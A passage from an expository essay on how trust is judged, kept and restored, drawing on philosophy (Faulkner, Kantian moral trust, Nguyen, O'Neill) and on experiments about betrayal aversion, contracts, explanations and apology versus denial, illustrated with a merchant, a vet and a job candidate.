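| One honest sale to an unobserved traveller | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.83 |
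| Two such sales, independent of each other | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| One overcharged traveller | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| One honest sale to a traveller he took for an inspector | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.5 |

One overcharge is stronger evidence than one honest sale because a principled merchant would rarely overcharge anyone. The last row shows why it is hard to test someone deliberately. If the woman sends a friend to the shop dressed as a traveller and the merchant sees through it, she learns nothing from his fair price. She is also unlikely to hear about the most informative sales, because travellers seldom find out whether they paid too much.

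The regulars' reports rule out a merchant who cheats everyone, and suggest that he will charge her fairly as long as she is a regular too. They would also be good evidence that he is principled if he had often been tempted to cheat. If a prudent merchant would overcharge a regular once in every twenty sales, the probability that he would make a hundred honest sales in a row is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A hundred honest sales would then raise her probability that this merchant is principled above 0.99. So she needs to know how often he was tempted as well as how he behaved, because she will be far too confident in him if she imagines temptations he never had.

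Her conclusion also depends on her starting estimate. If only one merchant in ten in that part of the country is principled, the cousin's lamp raises the probability that this one is from 0.1 to just 0.35.

### Relying on a stranger

A traveller who walks into the shop knows even less than she does. The traveller faces what Faulkner calls the "problem of trust", which arises when three things are true. Relying on the other person could leave you worse off than if you hadn't. You both know that you will deal with each other only once, or a fixed number of times. And you know nothing about this person's own motives, although you do know that people in their position have something to gain by letting you down. People rely on strangers like this every day, yet doing so seems unreasonable if it is reasonable to rely on people only when you have grounds for thinking them reliable.

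Faulkner calls the problem practical rather than epistemic, because it concerns whether it is rational to rely on someone. Knowing that the merchant had good character would solve it, but so would knowing that he feared a fine. The town can therefore solve it by appointing an inspector. The philosopher David Gauthier complains that such solutions miss the point. He wants to explain how it can be rational to cooperate simply because both sides gain from it.

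Gauthier's explanation is that people do better in the long run if they are willing to cooperate on fair terms with others who are willing too, even when they could gain more by cheating. Cheats lose out because other people avoid dealing with them. This works only if people can recognise a cheat, or if cheats are so rare that mistakes do little harm. Faulkner asks what reason a stranger has to believe either of these things, and borrows an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Monarch butterflies taste bad and have bright wings that warn birds off. Viceroys are good to eat but look like monarchs, so blue jays leave them alone. Mimics flourish when they are few, but as they multiply, the birds have less reason to avoid bright wings. The eventual number of mimics depends on the details of how the species evolve. In the same way, the proportion of honest merchants depends on the society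 they live in, and has to be found by investigating that society.

Faulkner's own solution is that a trusting person presumes, without needing evidence of motive, that the other will do the right thing. The presumption is reasonable, in his view, because we value trusting and being trustworthy for their own sake, as well as for practical benefits such as lamps and fair prices. The traveller can keep presuming this even if she worries that some merchants cheat. But if she has concrete evidence that this merchant cheats, she will ordinarily stop trusting him and need some other reason to rely on him.

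People may also presume the best of someone because they depend on that person. *Normal Acts of Irrational Trust* (Weber, Malhotra and Murnighan, 2005) suggests that dependence makes people anxious, and that they relieve the anxiety by coming to see the other person as trustworthy. This is a theoretical model, not an experimental result. If it is right, a traveller who needs a lamp before dark will tend to think better of the merchant at dusk than at noon, when her need is less urgent.

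Faulkner's argument may well justify the traveller in buying the lamp. It is less useful to the woman who has moved to the town, because she has time to look for evidence and, if there are two merchants, presuming that both are honest would hardly help her choose between them.

### Comparing a person with an ideal

In *A Kantian Account of Moral Trust*, Israel (2024) thinks that reasonable trust requires some assessment of the person trusted. He criticises Guy Longworth's 2017 argument that needing someone's cooperation can be reason enough to trust them, unless there is too much evidence against them. Israel finds this naive and expects that people who trusted this way would be repeatedly disappointed.

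Israel writes about what he calls moral trust, which is relying on someone to treat us as morality requires. Suppose you tell a friend that you have been unfaithful to your partner. If you trust her morally, you can expect her to urge you to put things right, not to help you hide it. You can also expect her to keep her promises to you even if the friendship ends. Israel says the prudent merchant doesn't deserve this kind of trust.

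Israel derives a duty to be trustworthy from Kant's Formula of Humanity, which requires us to treat people always as ends and never merely as means. Someone who makes a false promise violates this formula because his victim can't agree to what he is really doing or share his purpose. According to Israel, respecting people involves acting in ways they can rely on and recognise as a basis for trust. A merchant might do this by writing his prices on a board and weighing everything in front of the customer. But a prudent merchant has good commercial reasons to do the same, so this conduct alone doesn't show whether he is moved by respect.

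Kant thought that nobody can be certain of another person's motives, so Israel needs a way to judge people by their conduct. Israel starts from Kant's "Kingdom of Ends", an ideal community whose members all act on moral laws they share. Christine Korsgaard has written about a small "neighbourhood" of this kingdom, made up of people who treat one another as its members would. Israel suggests that we imagine how a perfectly trustworthy person would behave in such a relationship, then compare that with the behaviour of the person we are thinking of trusting. If their behaviour comes close to the ideal over a wide enough range of situations, he thinks this is some evidence of a good disposition, though never conclusive.

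A close match isn't always good evidence. The merchant's hundred sales to his regulars are exactly what an ideal merchant would have done, but they don't help the woman decide whether he is principled. Israel's requirement of a wide range helps only if the range includes situations where a self-interested person would probably have behaved differently. If your friend kept an inconvenient promise to someone she had fallen out with, that is better evidence than any number of birthday presents.

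The method also depends on the truster having the right ideal. Kant held that if a murderer comes to your door and asks whether your friend is hiding inside, you must not lie. Israel defends this by pointing out that the friend, knowing that you always tell the truth, can count on this and escape. But many people would think a friend who gave them away to a murderer was far from ideal, however predictable he was. They would therefore get quite different results from Israel when comparing someone with a perfectly trustworthy person.

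### A person or a lottery

Philosophers disagree about whether people should judge one another by their motives. Several experiments offer evidence about whether people actually do. Most measure how much people trust someone, which doesn't show whether that person is trustworthy.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, compared taking a risk on another person with taking the same risk on chance. They tested 145 students in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. In one version, 31 of the students could either take $10 for certain, with a partner also receiving $10, or let the partner decide. The partner could then choose $15 each, or take $22 and leave the first player with $8. In a second version, 29 first players had the same choice, with the same sums for them and their partners, but a draw from an urn settled the outcome. A further 25 students played the lottery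 without a partner.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked each first player how probable the $15 would have to be before they would give up a certain $10 for a chance of either $15 or $8. A person who cares only about average winnings would need a probability of 2/7, or about 0.29, since 2/7 × 15 + 5/7 × 8 = 10. On average, people who played alone asked for 0.37, those with a passive partner for 0.32, and those whose partner would decide the outcome for 0.54.

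Bohnet and Zeckhauser conclude that people dislike being betrayed, apart from losing the money. The average answer gives a rough idea of how much. If a first player otherwise cares only about average winnings, asking for 0.54 implies that ending up with $8 because of her partner's choice is as bad for her as ending up with about $4 by chance. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues later ran a similar comparison in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States, and also found that people were generally less willing to take a risk on a person than on chance.

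Bohnet and Zeckhauser acknowledge that their participants may instead have disliked giving up control, having to judge a stranger, or earning money through someone else's kindness. They think the betrayal explanation fits better with other experiments, in which employers who had offered a high wage were willing to pay to punish workers who then shirked.

These results are what we would expect from Baier's distinction between betrayal and disappointment. They don't show that people trust according to motive, because the participants knew nothing about their partners' motives. They also don't show whether the participants were good judges of character. The 0.54 is the probability they wanted, which may be quite different from the probability they expected. Only 9 of the 31 partners chose to share equally, so on average a first player had almost nothing to gain by trusting one.

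### What people infer from a contract

A partner under a binding contract is in much the same position as the merchant with his regulars, because a selfish person and a decent one will both do what the contract requires. *Doing Away with Lawyers*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes an experiment on this that Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan published in 2002. In their simple version of the Trust Game, the first player could keep $8 or pass it on, in which case it was tripled to $24. The second player could then split the money equally or keep $20 and return $4.

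The participants played four rounds. Malhotra and Murnighan told some of them that the second player had chosen a binding contract, and then, after two rounds, that the second player had rejected it. All of these participants passed the money on while the contract was in force, but only about 40% did once it was gone. Among participants who never had a contract, about 86% passed the money on at the start, and that figure didn't fall in the third round.

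Malhotra and Murnighan's explanation is that the contract seems to have kept people from seeing their partners' cooperation as a sign of trustworthiness. They are probably right that it had some such effect, and people would have been sensible to reason this way, because you learn nothing about a partner when he shares money he had to share.

But this can't be the whole explanation. If people had learned nothing from two rounds under a contract, their trust should have returned to roughly the 86% that other participants showed towards a new partner. Instead it fell to less than half of that. Another obvious reason is that the partner had just turned down the contract, and you might reasonably suspect that someone who no longer wants to be bound is planning to keep the $20. So trust seems to have fallen both because people lacked good evidence about the partner and because they had just seen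 some bad evidence. This finding is about the players doing the trusting, so it doesn't show whether their partners deserved the loss of trust.

Kuwabara describes a growing body of research with results similar to this experiment's, in which conspicuous enforcement leads people to attribute cooperation to rewards and penalties, and to trust less once the enforcement ends. *Trust and collaboration in the aftermath of conflict* (Malhotra and Lumineau, 2011) examines firms that had been through a dispute. Contract clauses meant to control the other side were associated with more trust in its competence but less in its goodwill. On balance, firms with such clauses were less likely to go on working together. The cause is uncertain, because firms may write stricter contracts with partners they already distrust.

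Robbins (2016) argues in *When Social Constraints Increase Trust* that contracts and rules needn't undermine trust. He ran two online survey experiments in the United States, with 1,388 and 1,419 participants. In the first, people read ten short descriptions of a car mechanic, and in the second, ten descriptions of a student on a group project. He randomly varied details such as whether there was a binding contract and whether the person seemed to have goodwill. Participants rated how much they trusted each person and whether they put the person's trustworthiness down to character or outside pressure.

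Contracts and rules increased trust among participants who thought outside pressure made the person trustworthy. They made little or no difference to participants who credited the person's character, who trusted more anyway. This is roughly what one would expect if people cared about motives, since someone who thinks a mechanic is honest by nature doesn't gain much from a contract with him.

It is uncertain, though, whether crediting a mechanic's character led participants to trust him or the reverse. Robbins could randomly assign who read about a contract, but not who credited the mechanic's character. Some participants may have trusted a mechanic first, perhaps because of his reputation, and attributed good motives to him afterwards. The mechanics were also imaginary, so nobody could be right or wrong to trust them.

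Robbins draws on an older finding in psychology that people tend to explain what others do by their character, even when circumstances explain it well enough. In his example, a customer who gets bad service in a restaurant decides that the waiter is lazy, when there has been a death in the waiter's family. The same habit can make people too generous. If the woman choosing a merchant overlooks how much he stands to lose by cheating his regulars, she may take his hundred honest sales as proof of his principles.

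### Helping without counting the cost

When it is hard to tell someone's motives from what they do, we can sometimes learn more from how they decide. In *Inference of Trustworthiness From Intuitive Moral Judgments*, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) studied how people regard those who refuse to judge certain acts by their results. They used dilemmas such as whether to push one man to his death to save several others. Participants generally saw people who said it was wrong to push him as more trustworthy than people who said it was right, and trusted them more in games played for money.

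This is understandable, because a person who thinks that some things must not be done seems less likely to change his mind when the costs and benefits change. The trouble with the prudent merchant was that he might do so. But expressing a moral opinion is easy, so the merchant could easily learn to give the popular answer. Also, some people who would push the man to save the others would never consider cheating a customer.

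Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness*, come closer to testing whether people are right to trust on such grounds. In one of their experiments, a player decided whether to help someone else at a cost, and could check the exact cost first. Another player then decided how much money to trust the first player with. Players who helped without checking the cost received more trust than those who checked and then helped. The extra trust was justified in the sense that they also gave back more of the money.

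This makes helping without looking rather like the merchant's honest sale to the cousin, because a calculating person is less likely to do it. But players more often chose not to look at the cost when they knew that others could see how they were deciding, so some were presumably trying to make a good impression. A merchant who noticed his regulars listening while he served a traveller could do the same by naming the fair price without stopping to think.

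## Why does an accurate explanation of one's reasons help to keep trust?

The woman who has just moved to the merchant's town could ask him why he charges everyone the same. He might lie, but if he answered truthfully, she would learn his reason, which she couldn't learn from even a hundred fair sales. She would have to listen carefully, though, because people asked for their reasons often give something other than their reasons.

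### Explaining, justifying and excusing

Suppose the merchant raises the price of lamp oil from 5 pence to 6, and a customer asks why. If he answers that his supplier has started charging him more, and that was why he raised the price, he has given an explanation, which states his motivating reason. If he answers that 6 pence is a reasonable price for good oil, he has given a justification, or justifying reason, which may be true even if it played no part in his decision. The same reason can be both, but a reason such as "I thought you wouldn't notice" could only explain the rise, not justify it.

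People make excuses for things they admit were wrong, or at least fell short. Suppose a friend promised to ring you before your early train and didn't. She might say that her phone died in the night. That explains her silence without giving a reason for it, because she never decided not to ring. If the excuse is true, her silence had nothing to do with how much she cares about you.

A justification passed off as an explanation is especially hard to detect. A journalist who checks what the corrupt Chancellor says about sugar and child obesity will find that it is true, because her only false claim is that these facts are her reason for acting.

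### What an explanation can do

Ruth's elderly dog has a lump on its leg, and her vet advises against removing it. When she asks why, he says that the dog has a weak heart and might die under the anaesthetic. In one version of the story, this is why he advised against the operation. In another, the dog does have a weak heart, but the vet would have operated anyway if his last operation of this kind hadn't gone badly and shaken his nerve.

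His answer gives Ruth evidence about his competence and his motives. He has evidently listened to the dog's heart and thought about the anaesthetic, and he seems to care more about the dog than about his fee. She can check some of this by asking another vet to listen to the heart. If his answer is false and she believes it, she will have more confidence in him as a surgeon than she should. If she then finds out, she will start to doubt everything else he has explained to her over the years, including what was true.

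The answer also lets Ruth predict what he will do in new cases. If the dog's heart was the real reason, he should be willing to remove a similar lump from her healthy young cat, and he might reconsider operating on the dog if tablets helped its heart. If he has lost his nerve, he will probably find a reason not to operate on the cat either. Ruth may believe a false explanation for years, because it misleads her only when the false reason and the real one favour different advice. If she discovers that the reason was false, she still won't know the real one, so she will no longer know what to expect from him.

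Giving a reason also commits the vet to it to some extent, perhaps in the way Hawley thinks people can take on commitments without explicitly promising anything. If he proposes next month to clean the dog's teeth under a full anaesthetic, Ruth can say, "I thought its heart was too weak." He may have a good reply, since an infected tooth could be more dangerous than the lump, but he owes her one. A false reason can commit him too, because he may have to act on it for a while to avoid exposure, but only while Ruth remembers the conversation. If he was really worried about the heart, he would be just as careful even if she had forgotten it. Once Ruth discovers that he invented his reason, she can no longer expect the reasons he gives to restrain him.

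Finally, by answering her at all, the vet acknowledges her right to ask. He treats himself as answerable to her, as a truster who takes the participant stance already does. Doctors have not always thought they owed their patients such answers. Moore (2018) recalls a 1961 survey suggesting that 90% of doctors who diagnosed cancer would choose not to tell the patient. Some feared, without good evidence, that patients might kill themselves, and some felt that treatment was futile. Moore takes the survey as a reminder that experts often distrust lay people.

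A patient who believes a doctor's false answer thinks she has respected his right to ask, and may plan his next year around what she said. When he finds out, he may resent the pretence more than he would have resented a refusal, because after a refusal he would at least have known that he still didn't have an answer. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, says deceivers don't treat others as moral equals, because they excuse themselves from obligations that they rely on others to meet. She thinks an honest mistake is much less serious. That would presumably include a vet's sincere mistake about his own reasons, although Ruth's predictions would be no better than if he had lied.

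### The merchant who admits his motive

When the woman asks the merchant about his fixed prices, he tells her the truth. "My trade depends on it," he says. "If people heard that I'd cheated one customer, I'd lose the rest."

This lowers her opinion of his virtue. Suppose she first thought he was equally likely to be principled or prudent, and that a principled merchant would describe himself like this with probability 0.05 and a prudent one with probability 0.3. By Bayes' rule, her probability that he is principled falls from 0.5 to about 0.14. She would have learned much less if he had said he was honest on principle. Most principled merchants would say so (perhaps 0.9), but so would many prudent ones (0.6), so her probability would have risen only to 0.6.

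In return, she now knows when she can rely on him. She can buy lamp oil without worrying, because her neighbours buy it too and would notice an overcharge. She should be more careful about remedies. Say the expensive one earns him 12 pence more than a cheap one that works as well, and a bad reputation would cost him 100 pence. If there is only a 5% chance that she will ever discover that the cheap one works as well, he can expect to lose 5 pence by misleading her, so he will recommend the expensive one. But if she mentions that her sister is a nurse and will look at whatever she buys, the chance of discovery might rise to 50% and his expected loss to 50 pence, and she can then expect good advice. If he had claimed to be principled and she had believed him, she might not have thought to mention her sister.

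It is less clear whether his honesty has kept her trust or only given her good reason to rely on him. On prices, it looks like reliance. She plans on his charging fairly while doing so is profitable, as she might plan on a ferry that sails whenever there are enough passengers. If he overcharges her in the week before he sells the shop, he will have wronged her, but he never led her to expect better. Hawley could still call this trust if she regards his fixed prices as a commitment. On the steady-motive reading, admitting his motive doesn't make him more trustworthy about prices, because the motive hasn't changed.

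However, she may have begun to trust him to tell her the truth about himself. If she learned that he had already agreed to sell the shop when he gave her that answer, she would probably feel let down, even if he never overcharged her. He had left out the fact that mattered most to someone relying on his concern for his trade.

His frankness might also be calculated, since people tend to believe a man who admits to being selfish. *Trust in Scientific Expertise and the Varying Demands of Value Transparency*, which is about experts disclosing their values and interests, mentions a false sense of trust as one of the dangers of transparency. The woman would be in this danger if the merchant's frankness impressed her so much that she took his word about the remedies as well. But if his account of himself is both true and complete, she can't discover a worse motive later. A prudent merchant who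 had claimed to be principled would always risk being found out, and she might then stop relying on him even for lamp oil, where his prudence would have protected her.

### The broker's reasons

von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, argues that trust requires some insight into how and why a person acts. His paper is about why people don't trust artificial intelligence, but his argument starts with trust between people. To trust someone, he says, you must have good reason to believe not only that they are competent but also that they would act on your behalf, which means in your interests and in keeping with your values. He thinks you can't have good reason to believe this unless you have some understanding of how and why they would do what you have entrusted to them.

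Von Eschenbach gives the example of a broker who is good at her job, doesn't steal her client's money and earns him a good return. The client is strongly committed to fighting climate change, but the broker has knowingly invested his money in fossil fuel companies. Von Eschenbach thinks the client might be justified in feeling betrayed despite his profit, especially if the broker knew about his commitment.

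This shows that a truster may want more than a good result, but it is less clear that he needs an explanation. The client's complaint is about where his money went, and he could have learned that from a list of his investments. The broker's reasons would matter more if she had bought him shares in wind farms only because they were rising. He would be delighted with the list, but if coal did better next year she would buy coal, and he could have foreseen that only from an accurate account of her reasons.

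The client could also have good reason to believe that the broker would respect his values without knowing anything about how she thinks. His aunt might have used her for twenty years and found that she always followed instructions of this kind. Von Eschenbach treats some insight as necessary for well-placed trust, though he doesn't ask for much. He says that a patient needn't understand the biology behind a doctor's decision if he can see that it is competent and in his interests. Nor would it help the patient to know what was happening in the doctor's brain. But even this requirement seems too strong, since Baier's travellers fall asleep among strangers whose reasons they know nothing about. It is more plausible that trust can begin without an explanation but may not last if one is refused. If the client found coal on his statement and the broker wouldn't tell him why, he would have good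 reason to take his money elsewhere.

### Can you ask for reasons and still trust?

If a man asks his wife every evening why she is twenty minutes late, her accurate answers won't help their marriage much. By the second week she will probably hear the question as an accusation.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks of trust as an unquestioning attitude, which *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* describes as a disposition to put questions about reliability out of mind. The paper argues that people who use software to help them make decisions can't take this attitude while examining the software's explanations critically, which they have to do to benefit from them. A similar difficulty would arise between two people. Ruth, for example, can't check her vet's reasoning for mistakes while putting the possibility of mistakes out of her mind.

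But she can do these things at different times. She might question him closely about the first operation, find that his answers hold up, and not think to question him about the next one. O'Neill says that well-placed trust grows out of active inquiry, which in traditional relationships meant talking to people over time, asking questions and seeing whether their claims held up. Two people can also divide the work, as the paper on software also suggests. One member of a couple might go through the builder's estimate line by line, while the other lets him get on with the job.

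Many questions aren't about reliability. Ruth may ask about her dog's heart because she wants to know whether the dog can still go for long walks. A competent vet will often tell her before she asks, so she doesn't have to wonder whether the question would offend him.

### Reasons that other people can't follow

Some experts can't fully explain their reasons. Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, points out that many of these reasons are inaccessible to non-experts. It takes training to assess a climate model, even if the scientist has written down every step. Other reasons are hard to put into words. An experienced paediatrician may see at a glance that a baby needs urgent attention, from a combination of its skin tone, movements and eye contact.

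Nguyen is mainly concerned with what happens when experts have to justify themselves to the public. They may invent acceptable reasons, as when a doctor acts on a trained instinct and then records a reason that fits the official criteria. This is O'Neill's worry, but Nguyen thinks the pressure can also change what experts do. Congress criticised the National Endowment for the Arts, which funds the arts in the United States, because plays it had supported did badly at the box office. Nguyen imagines two possible responses. The Endowment could have ruled out plays with poor commercial prospects and then chosen the best of the rest, or started choosing plays for how much money they were likely to make. In the second case, it would no longer have been using its knowledge of theatre.

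People sometimes adopt public standards as their own. Nguyen cites research by Espeland and Sauder on the rankings of American law schools published by *US News & World Report*. At first, administrators weighed the rankings against other things they valued. Within a decade, most of them seemed to have made a high ranking their main goal.

Nguyen deliberately chose extreme cases, in which large institutions report to people who have little time or expertise. But something similar could happen on a smaller scale. If the way Ruth's dog stood worried her vet, but she would accept only a test result as a reason, he might tell her about a slightly abnormal blood test that hadn't influenced him. After seeing enough owners like Ruth, he might pay less attention to how dogs stand.

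He could instead say, "Your dog doesn't look right to me, and I can't tell you exactly why." This explains little, but it is accurate. Ruth learns what moved him, and that a normal blood test probably wouldn't change his mind. She can't use it to judge his competence, though, and a lazy vet could say the same to avoid a difficult operation. Nguyen admits that outsiders find it very hard to tell corruption from good judgement that they can't follow. Ruth would do better to get a second opinion than to press this vet for reasons she can understand.

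Nguyen makes an exception for decisions that depend on a person's own values. Doctors know what a treatment is likely to do, but patients know more about what they want from their lives. Similarly, the broker has no special expertise in whether her client should accept a smaller profit to avoid investing in coal. Asking her to explain that choice in terms he can follow needn't interfere with her skill as an investor.

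Nguyen does not want to abolish public scrutiny either. He thinks we sometimes need it because we have reason to distrust people, and he quotes Jeremy Bentham's remark that, in framing laws, "suspicion cannot possibly be carried to too high a pitch". That much suspicion may be sensible towards legislators, but it would end most friendships.

### When honest people fail to explain themselves

An explanation can fail even if both people are honest and the speaker can put everything she knows into words. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, show this with a mathematical model. Their main interest is AI, but the model applies to any two parties. The explainer has a network of concepts and wants to explain one of them. To do so, she must find another concept that the listener already understands and connect the two. A molecular biologist might struggle to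 explain protein folding to a computer scientist until she happens to mention optimisation, which he knows well.

Truong and colleagues assume the most favourable conditions they can. Both parties want the explanation to succeed, they communicate perfectly, and every concept in the explainer's network is linked to every other. The explainer tries one concept at a time. If she has N concepts, including the one she wants to explain, and the listener shares K of the others, she will need N/(K + 1) attempts on average. With 300 concepts, she will need 150 attempts if they share one, 30 if they share nine, and 10 if they share 29.

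Each attempt takes time, and neither of them knows how many concepts they share. When an attempt fails, they have some reason to think they share fewer than they had hoped. Eventually it may be rational to give up, even if they would have succeeded by continuing.

For example, suppose the biologist and the computer scientist think it equally likely that they share 29 of her other 299 concepts or none of them. Success would be worth 100 to them, and each attempt takes effort worth 3. The first attempt has a 4.8% chance of success, so it is worth 4.8 on average and they should try it. After nine failures, the next attempt has only a 2.8% chance, so they should stop. But if they do share 29 concepts, there is still a 39% chance that the first nine attempts will all fail, and two honest and sensible people would then give up on an explanation they could have completed.

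Real explainers don't choose concepts at random. A vet who has talked to hundreds of owners about anaesthetics will have a good idea where to start. The model is too optimistic in other respects, because it assumes that the listener will accept any chain of connections, however long. Truong and colleagues conclude that people must sometimes rely on trust because explanation has failed. They consider trust an inferior substitute, since someone who accepts a conclusion on trust can't easily apply it to new problems or explain it to anyone else.

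The model is about explaining why a claim is true, which is often harder than explaining one's motive. Ruth may never understand how an anaesthetic affects a weak heart, but she can easily understand that the vet is afraid of killing her dog. He can therefore accurately explain to her why he won't operate, even if she has to take his medical judgement on trust.

### Honesty without full disclosure

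O'Neill thinks that "deception is the real enemy of trust" and that secrecy often does no harm. In her view, trustworthy people need not be as open as possible, even if accurate explanations help to keep trust. Close relatives may trust one another completely without sharing every detail of their finances or love lives. Publicity can even make people less honest. An employer who expects others to see a reference may write something bland and evasive, although he would have answered a private question frankly.

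People can keep some of their reasons to themselves without saying anything false, so discretion is compatible with accuracy. *Glass Hospitals* similarly argues that medical experts' trustworthiness doesn't depend on a general rule of transparency, and that healthy trust needs discretion. It doesn't suggest that experts should lie or deceive.

An explanation can mislead by leaving out a reason. Suppose Ruth's vet won't operate on her dog, and he mentions the dog's heart but not that he has lost confidence in his own surgery. She may bring him the cat next month, confident that he is willing to operate. He doesn't have to tell her everything on his mind, but he shouldn't leave out a reason if knowing it would change what she relies on him to do.

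Sometimes the reason for a decision is confidential. Imagine that Daniel asks his manager for a week off in June, and she refuses because a colleague will be having chemotherapy that week and has told her so privately. If the manager says that June will be busy, Daniel may accept this. But if June turns out to be quiet, he will wonder what she has against him. She could instead tell him that she has a reason she can't share, and that it has nothing to do with his work.

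That gives Daniel little evidence and doesn't help him guess what she would say about July. But it is a truthful answer to a question he was entitled to ask, and he could hold her accountable for it if he later found that she had refused because of his work. He has to trust her about the rest, which will be easier if the reasons she gave him in the past turned out to be true.

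## Do explanations restore trust after it has been broken?

Ruth may later find out that her vet's advice had nothing to do with her dog's weak heart. He could then apologise, deny it, or make an excuse, such as that he was exhausted that month. Psychologists and management researchers have run many experiments on which kind of reply restores trust.

### Apology and denial

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, showed 200 business students a video of a woman interviewing for a job as a senior tax accountant. The recruiter tells her that people at her last firm said she filed a tax return that understated a client's capital gains. In some versions they say she didn't know the tax rules well enough, and in others that she did it on purpose. She either admits it, apologises and says it won't happen again, or denies it and blames office politics.

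The students then rated her on seven-point scales. When the accusation was ignorance, they rated her integrity at 5.3 if she apologised and 4.3 if she denied it. When the accusation was fraud, they rated it at 2.7 if she apologised and 4.4 if she denied it. These gaps are about 0.9 and 1.3 standard deviations, which are large by psychologists' standards. The students were also more willing to hire her if she apologised for ignorance (4.6 against 4.2) or denied fraud (4.5 against 3.6), though these differences were smaller. But when they rated how far they would make themselves vulnerable to her, which is the closest measure of trust itself, the best reply didn't reliably depend on the accusation.

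Kim and colleagues explain the pattern by how people weigh evidence about others. Most of us assume that a good accountant can have a bad day but that a poor one can't produce excellent work, so we learn little about her ability from a single mistake. We treat a single dishonest act as much stronger evidence, because we assume that a crook can behave honestly when it suits him but that an honest person never falsifies a tax return. An accountant who admits a mistake therefore loses little trust, and her regret suggests that she will be more careful. If she admits fraud, she loses a great deal of trust, and promising to reform doesn't make up for it.

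The ratings fit the part about fraud better than the part about mistakes. If the apology had worked by persuading students that she would do better work in future, it should have raised their opinion of her competence. But they rated her competence about the same after an apology (4.6) as after a denial (4.5). The apology instead improved their opinion of her integrity, presumably because they thought that someone who admits a mistake must be fairly honest.

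Even denial, the better reply, didn't undo all the damage. In a pilot study, 71 other students rated their willingness to hire the candidate before and just after she was accused of fraud, without hearing her reply. Their rating fell from 4.8 to 2.0. When she denied the fraud in the main study, her rating was 4.5, most of the way back to 4.8, though the comparison is rough because the groups were different.

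The wrong tax return was the same in every version, so students' trust depended a great deal on whether they attributed it to ignorance or dishonesty. Ella's parents could likewise see Tom the babysitter's silence about her fall as a mistake or as deception. If he truthfully tells them that he didn't realise they would want to know, they may accept that it was a mistake. But a babysitter who had deliberately hidden the fall would have good reason to say the same thing.

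### When the truth comes out

In a second study, Kim and colleagues showed the interview to 444 students, who then read a memo about an investigation by the state accountancy board. Half read that the board had found her guilty, and the rest read that it had cleared her. The researchers could then see how her reputation was affected when her reply turned out to be true or false.

| Accusation | Ruling | Her reply | Was it true? | Her integrity | Willingness to hire her |
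|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Guilty | Apology | Yes | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Ignorance | Guilty | Denial | No | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Fraud | Guilty | Apology | Yes | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Fraud | Guilty | Denial | No | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Ignorance | Innocent | Apology | No | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Ignorance | Innocent | Denial | Yes | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Fraud | Innocent | Apology | No | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Fraud | Innocent | Denial | Yes | 5.3 | 5.7 |

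The candidate usually did better when she told the truth. The main exception was the candidate guilty of fraud, whose integrity the students rated about the same whether she had lied or confessed. Kim and colleagues call it irrational to penalise liars only slightly more than people who admit their guilt. Students who already knew that she had committed fraud may not have learned much more about her from the lie, but a confession should have improved their view of her integrity. Confessing did help when they decided whether to hire her, as the candidate who lied scored 1.25 points lower than the one who confessed.

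That penalty may still be too small to keep a guilty candidate honest. Suppose she cares only about getting the job, and so makes the same calculation as the prudent merchant. In the first study, where nobody knew the truth, denying fraud raised the students' willingness to hire her by 0.88 points. In the second, a denial that the board exposed lowered it by 1.25 points. If p is the chance of exposure, lying raises her expected rating when 0.88(1 − p) is greater than 1.25p, or when p is below about 41%. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different groups of students.

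Fuoli et al. report that later experiments have consistently found the same pattern, in which apology works better after failures of competence and denial works better after failures of integrity. In *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) describe two laboratory studies of people who decline to comment, with participants from two countries. They argue that silence, like an apology, does nothing to clear someone of dishonesty and, like a denial, gives no sign that someone who made a mistake will do better. A manager who refuses to comment because she is keeping a colleague's confidence may therefore lose trust that she deserves.

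A more recent experiment with about 200 participants, *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology*, suggests that the effect of a reply can last. Participants read new, positive information about a job candidate who had earlier either apologised for breaking someone's trust or denied it. They were still more willing to take a risk on a candidate who had apologised (5.3 against 4.4, a gap of 0.68 standard deviations). General trust was also higher after an apology, by 0.60 standard deviations, but the difference in emotional trust was small enough to be due to chance.

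### Excuses and justifications

Excuses and justifications have to explain something, but apologies and flat denials don't. A manager who cuts her staff's pay might say that the bank left her no choice, which is an excuse, or that the cut will save jobs, which is a justification.

Shaw, Wild and Colquitt's meta-analysis *To justify or excuse?* (2003) pooled results from earlier studies, covering 54 independent samples. Explanations strongly affected how fairly people thought they had been treated, and whether they cooperated, retaliated or withdrew. Excuses helped more than justifications, and explanations helped more when the outcome was bad.

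This may be because we blame people when we think they could and should have acted differently. The manager who blames the bank for the cut is claiming that she had no choice. If she says instead that the cut will save jobs, she admits that she had one, and her staff may think she chose wrongly.

The trade magazine PLANSPONSOR reported from the same research that an inadequate explanation may be worse than none. Managers seemed to do better if they denied responsibility or pointed to mitigating circumstances, as long as the circumstances were believable. But a false excuse can be believable too. If the manager's staff can't check what the bank told her, she can blame the bank for a cut she chose herself, and they may think better of her than if she had truthfully defended her decision.

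Shapiro (1991), in *The Effects of Explanations on Negative Reactions to Deceit*, studied people who had just heard that someone had deceived them. How much an explanation softened their disapproval and their wish to punish depended partly on how adequate they found it and how honest they thought the person giving it was. A practised liar can influence both impressions.

These studies also measured reactions other than trust. An employee might decide that his manager treated him fairly over the pay cut and still not believe her when she says there won't be another.

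### Promises after a lie

In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) measured trust more directly, with a seven-round version of the Trust Game. In each round, a participant could keep $6 or pass it to a partner, who would then have $18 to divide between them. The 262 participants believed their partner was another player, but the researchers had scripted his moves. He returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. Participants learned his choice after every round, even if they had kept their money.

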